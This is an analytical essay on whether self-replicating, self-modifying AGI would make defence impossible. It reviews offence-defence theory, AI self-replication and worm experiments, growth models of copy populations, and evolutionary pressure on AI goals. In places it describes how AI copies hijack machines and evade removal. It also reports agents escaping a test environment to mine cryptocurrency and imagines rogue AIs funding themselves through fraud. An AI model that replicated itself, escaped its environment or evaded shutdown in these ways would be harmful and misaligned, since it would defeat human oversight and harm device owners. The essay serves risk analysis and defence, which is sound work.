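# Would self-copying, self-modifying AGI make defence impossible?

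## The claim and the steps it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. According to one argument about catastrophic risk, attack will always beat defence once an AGI can copy and modify itself. The strongest form of the claim is that AGIs will copy themselves easily and change as they do, and that some of the changed versions will pursue goals hostile to humanity. At least one of these would get through, even if the defenders had AGIs of their own, and the first to do so would cause irreversible damage. Humanity would then lose sooner or later, however much it spent on defence.

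Whether the claim is true matters for policy. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggest that if defensive AI could tip the balance towards defence, the world might rely less on pauses and other measures that need global agreement. If the claim holds, the world does not have that option, and safety depends on nobody ever building or releasing a dangerous AGI.

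### Basic terms

To count as AGI, a system must be skilled as well as general. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, instead uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that perform a wide variety of tasks, whether or not they match skilled people at them. Barten and Martin use "takeover-level AI" for AI powerful enough to seize control from humans. "Superintelligence" usually means a system far beyond the best human minds. These differences matter because an argument that works for a superintelligence may fail for a system only as able as a good engineer.

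Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are large webs of simple connected units. The weights are numbers that set the strength of each connection, and training adjusts them until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download that file and run or alter the model.

A version is one set of weights and instructions, and many copies of it may run at once. All copies of a version start with the same abilities, flaws and goals, so a defender who learns to recognise one copy has learned something about the rest. But deleting a copy does not delete the version if the version's file survives elsewhere.

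Replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. A person downloading an open-weight model does not count as replication. Self-modification means that an AI system changes its own weights, code, instructions or stored notes, or builds a successor. The result may differ from the original in ability, goals or both.

Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. They add that the relevant humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Under this definition, an AGI that faithfully serves a hostile owner is aligned with that owner but dangerous to everyone else. Barten and Martin expect takeover attempts involving such AGIs too, and conclude that an existential threat could remain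 even if researchers solved alignment in the technical sense.

The claim predicts an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Bengio and colleagues use a related term, "loss of control", for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. That outcome is grave, but the definition leaves open whether someone might eventually regain control.

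### The offence-defence balance

The idea of a balance between attack and defence comes from the study of war. The political scientist Robert Jervis used it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to explain why states that only want safety may still threaten one another. For Jervis, offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, note that Jervis meant both how much each side gets for its investment and how much a side gains by moving first. Most later scholars kept only the investment part.

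Territory is a poor measure for AGI. An intruder who copies a file leaves the original in place, and an AI system could do great harm without holding any ground. Later definitions are easier to apply to AGI because they compare costs. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat one that has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1, and a higher ratio favours the defender.

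The offence-defence balance can be defined without reference to territory, as what an attacker must spend to cause a given harm relative to what a defender must spend to prevent it. A field is offence-dominant when defenders cannot prevent serious harm even if they spend far more than attackers.

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that a single fixed ratio is too simple. It implies that if $3 million just offsets $1 million, then $6 million must just offset $2 million, and nothing guarantees this. It also treats success as all or nothing. They start instead from a function F(A, D), which gives the degree of success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. For a chosen level of success S*, their ratio is

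R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

The denominator is the smallest attacking investment that achieves S*. This ratio is the inverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's, so a larger value means an easier attack, and the 3:1 example becomes one third. The ratio also depends on D, so one can ask whether attack becomes easier or harder as both sides grow, which is the question that matters for AGI.

Other definitions are based on outcomes. Garfinkel and Dafoe also offer a measure of how well an attacker can expect to do at a fixed ratio of attacker to defender spending. Bengio and colleagues count both cost and consequence, so the balance shifts towards defenders when attacks become costlier or less consequential. A pure damage measure would multiply each attack's probability of success by the harm it does. Two fields can have the same cost ratio but very different expected damage if a breach loses a day's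 work in one and kills a million people in the other.

The cost ratio is still the better tool for this claim. If an AGI can copy itself, either side can turn money and computer chips into more workers, so spending is a natural common measure. The argument also needs separate steps for who wins a contest and how bad a defeat would be. The cost ratio keeps these questions apart, while expected damage combines them.

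It fits poorly in several places, including measurement. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions cost estimates for offensive cyber operations that vary by six orders of magnitude, and doubts that a single definition of the balance is feasible or even desirable.

Another is motive. The United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities with Stuxnet, a computer worm, which is a program that spreads by copying itself. According to ISSF, a forum for security studies, research by Rebecca Slayton found that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions. The defence had the advantage on cost alone, but both sides appeared to value the nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so having to spend more than the defenders was no reason for the attackers to hold back. In the Belfer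 Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Slayton therefore prefers to compare benefit minus cost for each side, and only for specific operations between specific adversaries.

AGI adds difficulties of its own. A misaligned system might not pay for its own attack. Barten and Martin imagine one that hires people with money from hacked accounts, so that the victims finance the attack. Some harms may also be impossible to prevent, however much the defender spends. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein predictor that still cannot easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker model. In such cases the ratio shows only that the defender loses, and it is more useful to estimate the size of the harm.

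### The argument in five steps

1. An AGI can copy itself fast and cheaply.
2. It can modify itself, and some of the modified versions will be misaligned.
3. One such version is enough to cause an existential catastrophe.
4. Attackers with these abilities beat defenders who have them too.
5. Nobody can contain or reverse the damage.

Therefore humanity eventually loses.

The full claim is a composite. Different writers support different steps, often with reservations, and none of those named here defends all five.

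Step 1, on copying, depends less on the file than on whether a new copy has suitable chips, a way to pay for them or steal them, and enough time before an administrator notices. The AI keeps spreading only while the average copy sets up more than one further copy before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number. Barten and Martin assume that an offensive AI could spread to any server it managed to hack. Lohn lists the ease of copying information and capabilities among 48 features that other scholars have proposed as characteristic of cyber conflict. Defenders can copy a software patch or a defensive AI just as easily.

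Step 2 is that the AGI can change itself and that some of the changes will go wrong. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) lend this partial support in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*. They warn that modifying an AI system can introduce new vulnerabilities and unintended consequences, although in their examples people do the modifying. They also say that adaptability helps defenders, who can quickly repurpose a system against a new threat. Barten and Martin assume misalignment in their scenarios and do not try to show how often it would arise.

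Step 3, that one misaligned version is enough, goes further than a similar, familiar point about computer security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, while the defender must try to find them all. In this weakest-link problem, one flaw lets an intruder into one system, but a great deal must still happen between that break-in and the end of human control. Lohn lists "attackers only need one success" among nine arguments for offence, and lists the opposite observation, that attackers must penetrate every layer, among nine for defence.

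Barten and Martin come closest to bridging the gap with what they call the single domain theorem. They argue that the entire defence fails if offence wins in any one domain that is sufficient for takeover. They imagine an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades a person to copy it on to a system connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again. As a conditional, the theorem is nearly true by definition. The dispute is over whether such a domain exists. The same question arises for Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some technologies would by default let civilisation be devastated.

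Step 4 concerns a contest in which both sides have AGIs, so showing that an AGI could break through today's defences does not establish it. Barten and Martin think the attacker would still have an advantage, because a defensive AI must obey the law while an offensive one can steal, blackmail and trespass. They concede that lawful defenders have money, manpower, credibility and the help of the authorities. Their table rates biology as strongly offence-dominant and cybersecurity as moderately so, and leaves most other domains uncertain. They call these ratings speculative, and Barten says only about half of the post was written without AI assistance, so the table is little more than a record of their judgement. Corsi and colleagues also think that offensive uses of AI are often easier to develop than defensive ones, and Steven Byrnes has argued that good AGIs would not be enough to protect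 the world from out-of-control ones.

Several researchers dispute this step. In simple models of invasions and software attacks, Garfinkel and Dafoe find that when both sides invest more, offence benefits at low levels of investment and defence at high levels. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds the condition that companies must actually invest in their defence. Slayton calls the belief that offence dominates cyberspace "deeply misguided" and argues that what looks like an attacker's advantage mostly reflects attackers' simple goals and defenders' poor management. Lohn finds cyber conflict too varied to say in general which side AI will help.

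Arguments for step 5, on irreversible damage, tend to rely on definitions. Barten and Martin say that nobody could stop an AI after a takeover "by definition", but this doesn't show that an attack would get that far. The opposing idea is resilience, which Bengio and colleagues define as the ability of societal systems to absorb, adapt to and recover from shocks and harms. Lohn reports that many scholars regard the effects of cyberattacks so far as small and reversible, but accepts that cyberattacks could in principle lead to disasters in almost any other domain. Past cyberattacks therefore cannot show whether damage from AGI would be reversible.

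### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who say "offence wins" may mean that offence will gain a temporary advantage, that it will gain a permanent one, or that defenders are certain to lose. Each conclusion depends on different parts of the argument.

| Step | Edge for a time | Permanent edge | Certain defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fast, cheap copying | Until defenders adapt | Despite every later countermeasure | Long enough for one decisive attack |
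| 2. Modification and misalignment | Modification may help; misalignment not needed | Modification must keep helping attackers more; misalignment not needed | Both needed |
| 3. One version is enough | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| 4. Attack beats equally equipped defence | In some fields, for some years | At every later level of spending and technology | At least once, in a field on which survival depends |
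| 5. Irreversible damage | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

The first two columns do not require misalignment, because human criminals and hostile states could exploit an offensive advantage just as well. Such an advantage can also last for a long time without ending in ruin. Many people believe that attackers already have the advantage in cyberspace, and organisations that suffer break-ins mostly repair the damage and carry on. A greater advantage for offence does not always make matters worse, either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack, and argues that their welfare first falls and then rises as offence becomes stronger relative to defence. The model assumes that both sides are states with something to lose from war, so it may not apply to a misaligned AGI.

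A permanent edge is a much stronger claim than a temporary one, because it must survive every future improvement in defence. Seth Herd comes close to making the stronger claim in a comment on Barten and Martin's post. He expects the kind of defensive measures they discuss to work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can invent new strategies. He therefore expects them to provide only months or years of improved safety. His argument depends on the attacker becoming far more capable than an AGI, so it does not show that an ordinary AGI would defeat defenders of equal ability.

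Defeat could be certain even if offence had the advantage for only five years, provided that a misaligned version was sure to attack in that time and the damage was irreversible. Without such a guarantee, the argument has to rely on repeated chances of catastrophe. If the risk of an existential catastrophe is 1% every year and the years are independent, the chance of surviving a century is about 37%, and the chance of surviving five centuries is below 1%. If the yearly risk also starts at 1% but halves every ten years as defences improve, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is about 82%, although the yearly risk never reaches zero. To get from "possible every year" to "eventually certain", the argument therefore needs a further premise that the risk does not fall fast enough to leave a lasting chance of survival. The five steps do not supply that premise.

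## Copying: how fast AI systems can spread and what stops them

The first step is that an AGI could copy itself fast and cheaply. Researchers have tested part of this on today's AI systems, none of which is an AGI. They also removed obstacles that a real attacker would face, so the success rates mean little without a description of the set-up.

### The stages of replication

A conventional computer worm is a small program, and a copy of it will usually run on any machine of the right kind. An AI model needs a machine with enough memory to hold its weights, which may take up anywhere from a few gigabytes to over a terabyte. It also needs inference software, which runs the model to produce output. To do more than produce text, the model must have a harness, the surrounding program that lets it issue commands and read the results. A model working through a harness is usually called an agent.

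RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), breaks the job into four parts. As Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues set them out in 2025, an AI that replicates on its own must:

- obtain resources, such as computers to run on or the money to rent them;
- get its weights out of the place where its developer keeps them;
- set up a working copy on a new machine;
- keep that copy running for a long time.

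Some AIs can skip a stage of copying. Nobody has to steal the weights of an open-weight model, and an AI that hijacks other people's machines does not have to pay for computing power.

Black and colleagues gave 86 tasks to five leading models. They concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many components of it and were improving rapidly. AISI noted in a post on the results that the models did well at obtaining computing power, for instance at navigating the interfaces of companies that rent it out. The models struggled to install copies on new machines and to keep access to those machines. One task required an agent to deploy copies of itself across a network, and then tested whether a copy could do the same.

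AISI did not claim that a model able to do every component could also do the whole sequence. A model that fails any stage fails the sequence, so if it completed each of the four stages 80% of the time, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four only 41% of the time.

Researchers at Fudan University in China had already made a bolder claim in December 2024, when they announced that AI had crossed a "red line" by replicating itself. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, they gave tools for working with an operating system to one model from Meta and one from Alibaba, then told them to replicate. Meta's model produced a working copy in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. When programs clashed or hardware failed, the models often killed the competing program or restarted the machine. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*,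 a critique from a few weeks later, pointed to gaps in the statistics and noted that the copies ran on a separate filesystem. The trials therefore tested whether the models could install a copy without having to break into another computer or stay hidden on it.

### Breaking into other machines

By May 2026 some models could break into another computer and install a working model there, at least against weak targets. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes an agent that finds a flaw in a web application on another computer, uses it to get login details, and starts a working model there with a copy of its own harness and instructions. The new copy can then repeat the process on another target. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. A year earlier the figures were 6% for Anthropic's models and 0%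 for OpenAI's, according to an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

The agents installed the weights of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, rather than their own, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep those on servers they control. From the second generation onwards, the spread would depend on how well Qwen can break into machines, and Qwen did worse than Opus. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6–19% of attempts, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33%.

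These are success rates per attempt. The reproduction number also depends on how many attempts a copy makes before somebody removes it. If a copy succeeds 81% of the time but gets one attempt, it leaves 0.81 new copies on average, and the population dies out. At a 6% success rate, a copy that gets 20 attempts leaves 1.2 on average, and the population grows. The rise from 6% to 81% is strong evidence that the models became more skilled, but it does not by itself show that an outbreak has become possible.

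Palisade also made copying easier than it would be in a real attack. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that the network had deliberately placed flaws and that the models were told to copy themselves. The results therefore don't show whether an AI would try this unprompted. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity expert, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a far less frightening outcome in a company with even medium monitoring. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had used a locally run language model to do this outside a laboratory.

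Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade, thinks the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. But how often an AI succeeds in copying itself doesn't show how long the copies would survive once somebody started looking for them.

One successful copy also doesn't show that copying can continue for many generations. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a worm that uses an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each machine. If an attack fails, the worm can try a different one. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so defenders could stop them by fixing a known set of flaws.

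The worm is also designed to spread where few machines can run its language model. When it takes over a machine with a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models, it installs the model there. On a weaker device, it installs only the harness, which sends requests to an infected machine that has a GPU. Because several machines host the model, removing one of them does not stop the spread.

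Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and placed copies of itself on 20.4. The longest chain of copies averaged 5.1 generations per run and reached seven at most. Guan and colleagues describe the 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities. Their figure for the copies, 61.8% of the network, is correct.

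The worm also read public security advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that were published in 2026, after its language model's training had ended. A newly published flaw therefore gives this kind of worm a way into each affected machine until the owner installs the patch. The WannaCry worm spread worldwide in 2017 through a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

The share of machines infected is a poor guide to what would happen in a real company, because the researchers planted common weaknesses in every machine. They also chose not to give the worm any means of hiding, which makes it easier to catch than one from a determined criminal. The paper appeared before peer review was complete, and the researchers withheld parts of the method for safety reasons, so other groups cannot easily rebuild the worm to check the results.

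The worm runs on its victims' hardware, which is the cost finding that matters most for the offence-defence balance. Guan and colleagues conclude that each further infection costs the attacker nothing. Defenders, however, still have to clean every machine. Ordinary worms already gave attackers this advantage, but attackers can now combine it with attacks adapted to each target, which used to require paid experts.

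### Running on cheap devices

Palisade's agents and Guan and colleagues' worm both needed some machines with powerful chips. Household devices are easier to hijack but have little memory and slow processors. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, Anthropic, 12 October 2026) investigated whether an AI could run on such devices. The study left out the break-in because earlier work had covered it, and focused on whether an AI could install and run a model on unfamiliar hardware.

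In one test, the researchers ran Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B on 15 off-brand Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each and have at most 4 gigabytes of memory. No single box could hold the model, so they split it by hand. Each box handled two of the model's layers and passed its output to the next. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a 500-word answer takes about half an hour.

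Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under remote control), infected over 2 million devices, many of them television boxes of this kind. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that a network of that size could hold about 133,000 copies, at 15 devices per copy. Together, those copies would have only as much computing power as about 40 H100s, a type of GPU that data centres use. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of how much work a population of AIs can do. An AGI that needed a rack of data-centre chips to think at a useful speed would gain little from two million such devices, although a swarm of slow copies might still be hard to remove.

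In another test, Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough for an ordinary graphics card, had to get a model of similar size running on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, ranging from a hobbyist's circuit board to an Apple computer and a data-centre chip. It succeeded on eight. Conventional malware, by contrast, usually works only on the systems it was written for.

GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the study to complete the full sequence by itself. The researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, each with an access port that required no password. Starting from one agent, GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. But it has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. It was far too big for the imitation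 devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on each of them. The smaller open-weight models could not complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing them, even though they could ask a larger model for help.

In these tests, only models too large to fit on the devices have so far managed the whole sequence. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that Anthropic acknowledges it has not publicly demonstrated a replicator that spreads unaided among real consumer devices.

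Small models can narrow this gap without changes to their weights. In another experiment, each generation of Qwen3.5-9B left notes for the next about which approaches had worked or failed. The success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. Centrum.cz puts the improved rate at 61–84%, so 84% is the best result rather than a typical one. The notes recorded practical lessons about installation and would help most where later targets resemble earlier ones.

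Zhou and Freeman project that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they improve at their historical rate. Small replicators may become possible soon after. The projection is demanding, since these models would have to match one about 25 times their size. It also concerns performance on the simplified test, and a small model that passed would still have to find real devices, break into them, and keep running while owners switched off or replaced the devices.

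Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already warned in September that a lasting AI botnet might take over the whole internet within a year. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls Zhou and Freeman's post an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", and says that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, worries more about a worm that can improvise. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the scenario is reasonable to consider, but cautions against treating it as a prediction, because nobody yet knows how likely it is.

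Martin's objection works well against the claim of an immediate emergency, but it is weaker against the projection, which is based on the rate of improvement and not on how well small models perform now. Palisade's results show how much a success rate in this field can change in a year.

### How quickly defenders must remove copies

A simple model of growth shows what any of these speeds would demand of defenders. Let I be the number of running copies. Let b be the rate at which each copy makes new ones and r the rate at which defenders remove copies. Then

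dI/dt = (b − r)I

If both rates stay constant, the number of copies after a time t is

I(t) = I(0) × e^((b − r)t)

The average copy lasts for a time 1/r, so the reproduction number is b/r.

If nobody removes any copies, the population doubles in time T = ln 2 / b. Growth stops when r equals b, which means the average copy lasts T / ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. This is longer than one doubling time because some of the new copies come from other new copies. When the population has doubled, each original has made only 0.69 copies on average, fewer than the one it needs to replace itself.

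Suppose an AI spread from one copy to 13,000 in 12 hours while nobody removed any. That is 13.7 doublings, or one about every 53 minutes. To stop that growth, defenders would have to remove the average copy within about 76 minutes. Few organisations could do this by hand, so most would need automatic systems that detect a copy and disconnect the machine it is running on.

Defenders would have much more time if the copies ran on household devices. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. Centrum.cz reports set-up times of 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one. If each copy can install only one other at a time, the population cannot double in less than the set-up time. With a doubling time of five days, defenders have about 7.2 days to remove the average copy.

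Guan and colleagues' worm falls between these cases. It spread from one machine to a total of about 21 in seven days, doubling every 1.6 days on average. Growth in a network of 33 machines must slow as targets run out, so the early doublings were probably faster.

Clean-ups of older botnets give a rough idea of what defenders can achieve. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, mentions that isolating infected networks removed 92% of the Mirai botnet in 14 days. If the removal rate per infected device was constant and few devices were reinfected, the average infection lasted about 5.5 days.

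| Case | Doubling time without removals | Longest average lifetime that stops growth | Reproduction number if copies last 5.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast spread, assumed pace | 53 minutes | 76 minutes | About 105 |
| Average pace in Guan and colleagues' network | 1.6 days | 2.3 days | About 2.4 |
| Household devices, assumed pace | 5 days | 7.2 days | About 0.8 |

A clean-up at that pace would slowly shrink an outbreak on household devices, but it would fail against the two faster cases. With a doubling time of 53 minutes, it would make almost no difference. "Fast copying" therefore covers cases that need very different defences. For the slow case, internet providers could use methods they already have.

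If copying is fast, a small share of neglected machines can keep an outbreak going however well everybody else defends theirs. Suppose that 95% of copies land on well-monitored machines and last an hour, while 5% land on neglected ones and last 30 days. The average lifetime is then about 37 hours, which is short enough to stop the outbreak that doubles every five days but almost thirty times too long to stop the one that doubles every 53 minutes.

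### What slows the spread

The model assumes that copies always find new machines, and that each is as easy to infect as the last. Real outbreaks run out of targets. If N machines are vulnerable and suitable, the copying rate falls as copies occupy more of them:

dI/dt = b(1 − I/N)I − rI

When the copying rate b is larger than the removal rate r, the number of copies levels off at N(1 − r/b), where N is the number of suitable machines. If b is twice r, copies end up on half of those machines. Defenders can therefore reduce the number of copies by removing them faster or by making fewer machines suitable.

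The hardware requirement already makes N small for a capable AI. To reach 13,000 copies, it would need 13,000 machines that can each run a large model. Zhou and Freeman's method of splitting a model between weak devices increases N, but it makes each copy more fragile. If a copy depends on 15 devices and stores nothing twice, losing one device stops it. For the copy to last 7.2 days on average, each device would have to last about 108 days on average. The AI could keep duplicate parts of the model on other devices, but then each copy would need more devices.

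Bandwidth limits how quickly a model can copy itself. O'Reilly points out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be very conspicuous. At 100 megabits per second, each transfer would also take more than two hours, so a model of that size could not double its copies every 53 minutes. GLM-5.2 would need most of a day. Engineers can compress a model with 8 billion parameters to about 4 gigabytes, which would take between five and six minutes to send. Zhou and Freeman note that a worm could download its weights again from a public website. The infected machine would then have nothing large to upload, but the website's operator could notice the pattern or block the file.

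Detection depends heavily on who owns the machine. A company may have staff who watch for unusual traffic, and someone may notice the cost of a GPU that suddenly runs at full load. Many owners of cheap television boxes don't know that their device belongs to a botnet, and some of the boxes that Kimwolf infected shipped with the access port already open. For such devices, the internet provider can often act more effectively than the owner.

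Manufacturers can reduce the number of targets by not selling devices with default passwords, a practice UK law already forbids. Guan and colleagues suggest dividing networks into isolated parts, so that an intruder on one machine cannot reach all the others. They also suggest adapting their own worm to find and repair flaws. Repairs work less well against an adaptive worm than against a conventional one, because an adaptive worm can look for another flaw when one is closed. They still help if they leave fewer machines with any usable flaw. Zhou and Freeman expect AI botnets to adapt to defensive measures, but an AI still cannot break into a machine if it cannot find a usable flaw there.

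AIs could buy computing power as well as hack into machines, which weakens several of the limits at once. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made this argument in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). In its scenario, AIs outside human control earn money, for instance through online fraud, and spend it on computing power. They spread over many hidden groups of machines, which the authorities would struggle to find and shut down. METR saw no decisive barrier to a large population of such AIs, but it only analysed a scenario, so its work cannot establish how often such an AI would succeed.

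Rented servers have powerful chips and fast connections, and very large uploads to them don't look odd. The AI models in AISI's tests were already good at dealing with server rental companies. There is also some evidence that an AI might look for resources without being told to. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked with Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. But unlike infecting a television box, renting a server leaves an account and a payment history. Rental companies could check who their customers are and close a whole group of accounts when they discover one. An AI that rents machines would also have to keep earning money, whereas a worm can stay on a stolen machine for free.

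An outbreak can return after a successful clean-up. If defenders removed 99.9% of 133,000 copies and then stopped, the remaining 133, doubling every five days, would grow back to 133,000 in about 50 days. To prevent this, defenders must keep removing copies or close the flaws that let them in. A second clean-up should be easier, since defenders have had time to study the first outbreak and can search for the same weights and harness. They lose part of that advantage if the surviving copies have changed.

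## Self-modification: whether changed versions keep their goals

A changed copy may be harder to find. It may also pursue different goals from the original, which is the concern behind the second step of the argument. Today's models contain no list of goals to compare before and after a change. A model's goals depend on its weights and the text it receives, so researchers have to infer those goals from its behaviour.

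### Four kinds of modification

The easiest thing for an AI to change is its stored notes and instructions. The model stays the same but reads different text before it acts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents began a fresh session for each experiment and relied on a memory file of what they had already tried. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, inherited notes also helped the small model install copies.

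An AI that can write other software can also rewrite its harness if it has permission to edit the files. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the code.

Changing the weights is harder because the AI needs access to its own weights file, and training usually takes more memory than running the model. Claude cannot normally access its own weights, but an open-weight model on a hijacked machine has the file on that machine. To save memory, engineers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers to add to them. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study trained other models, not themselves.

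AI systems already do part of the work of building a successor. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure partly reflects Claude's assessment of its own role. The figure measures who does the research, so it doesn't rule out a successor with goals that nobody intended.

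No AI in these examples retrains itself and puts the result into use without anybody's approval. The kinds of change also differ in how easily a person can check them. An administrator can read a notes file and delete a bad line, but new weights are billions of numbers, and people can see their effect only by running the model.

### Selection for versions that spread

One argument that changed versions will become dangerous comes from evolution. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour AIs that are good at spreading, whatever their designers wanted. He calls such AIs "selfish" because their behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, even if they have no selfish intentions.

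Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- variation: individuals differ from one another;
- retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones;
- differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions depends on genes, so the logic can also apply to ideas, companies and software. The number of generations is what counts, and Hendrycks points out that AIs might modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

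Exact copies of one version fail the first condition, variation. A computer can check every digit of a copied file against the original, so it can catch almost all accidental copying errors. Selection among AI copies therefore requires modification as well as replication. Notes, edited code and retraining can all supply the variation.

AIs easily meet the retention condition, because a new version usually starts from an old one. Differential fitness is less certain, because goals matter to selection only if they affect how many copies an AI leaves. Hendrycks gives the example of companies that tell their AIs not to get caught breaking the law, rather than never to break it. An AI with the weaker rule has more options and will do better whenever a profitable crime would go unnoticed.

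But most AI models today spread because people choose to run them. Hendrycks counts this as selection too, and notes that an AI can win users by being useful or by only appearing useful. Customers and developers also drop models that misbehave, which favours well-behaved ones. He accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition and thwart selection. He presents his scenarios as hypothetical and does not measure how strongly selection acts on any existing group of AIs.

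The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites but does not work through, shows what such a measurement would need. Let z be a trait of each AI, w the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ the average of w. Let Δz be the difference in the trait between an AI and its copies. The average trait then changes over one generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The first term is the effect of selection, and it is positive if AIs with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is the effect of changes made during copying.

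Suppose 10% of AIs have a weakened constraint (z = 1) and leave 1.2 copies each on average, while the rest (z = 0) leave one each. Selection raises the share with the weakened constraint from 10% to about 11.8% in one generation. If somebody checks the new copies and restores the original constraint in 15% of those that inherited the weakened one, the second term exactly cancels the first, and the share stays at 10%.

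With no checks, a variant with the same advantage would grow from one AI in a thousand to half the population in about 38 generations. That would take about six months if each generation lasted five days, or 34 hours if it lasted 53 minutes. A small advantage can therefore matter a great deal, but only if the changed goal really gives one. If defenders find and remove the changed copies faster than the others, the advantage can turn into a disadvantage. Selection would then favour AIs that behave well and any that misbehave undetected.

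### Why an agent might protect its goals

A capable AI might not let its goals change. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) argues that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would protect its goals when it modified itself.

Omohundro starts from the premise that an agent judges each action by how well the outcome serves its current goals. A change to itself affects everything it does afterwards, so a faster algorithm would keep serving those goals, while a subtle change of goal would keep damaging them. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to study itself carefully, write its goals down clearly and protect them. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious suggestion gave it the goal of burning them, it would work against what it had wanted before.

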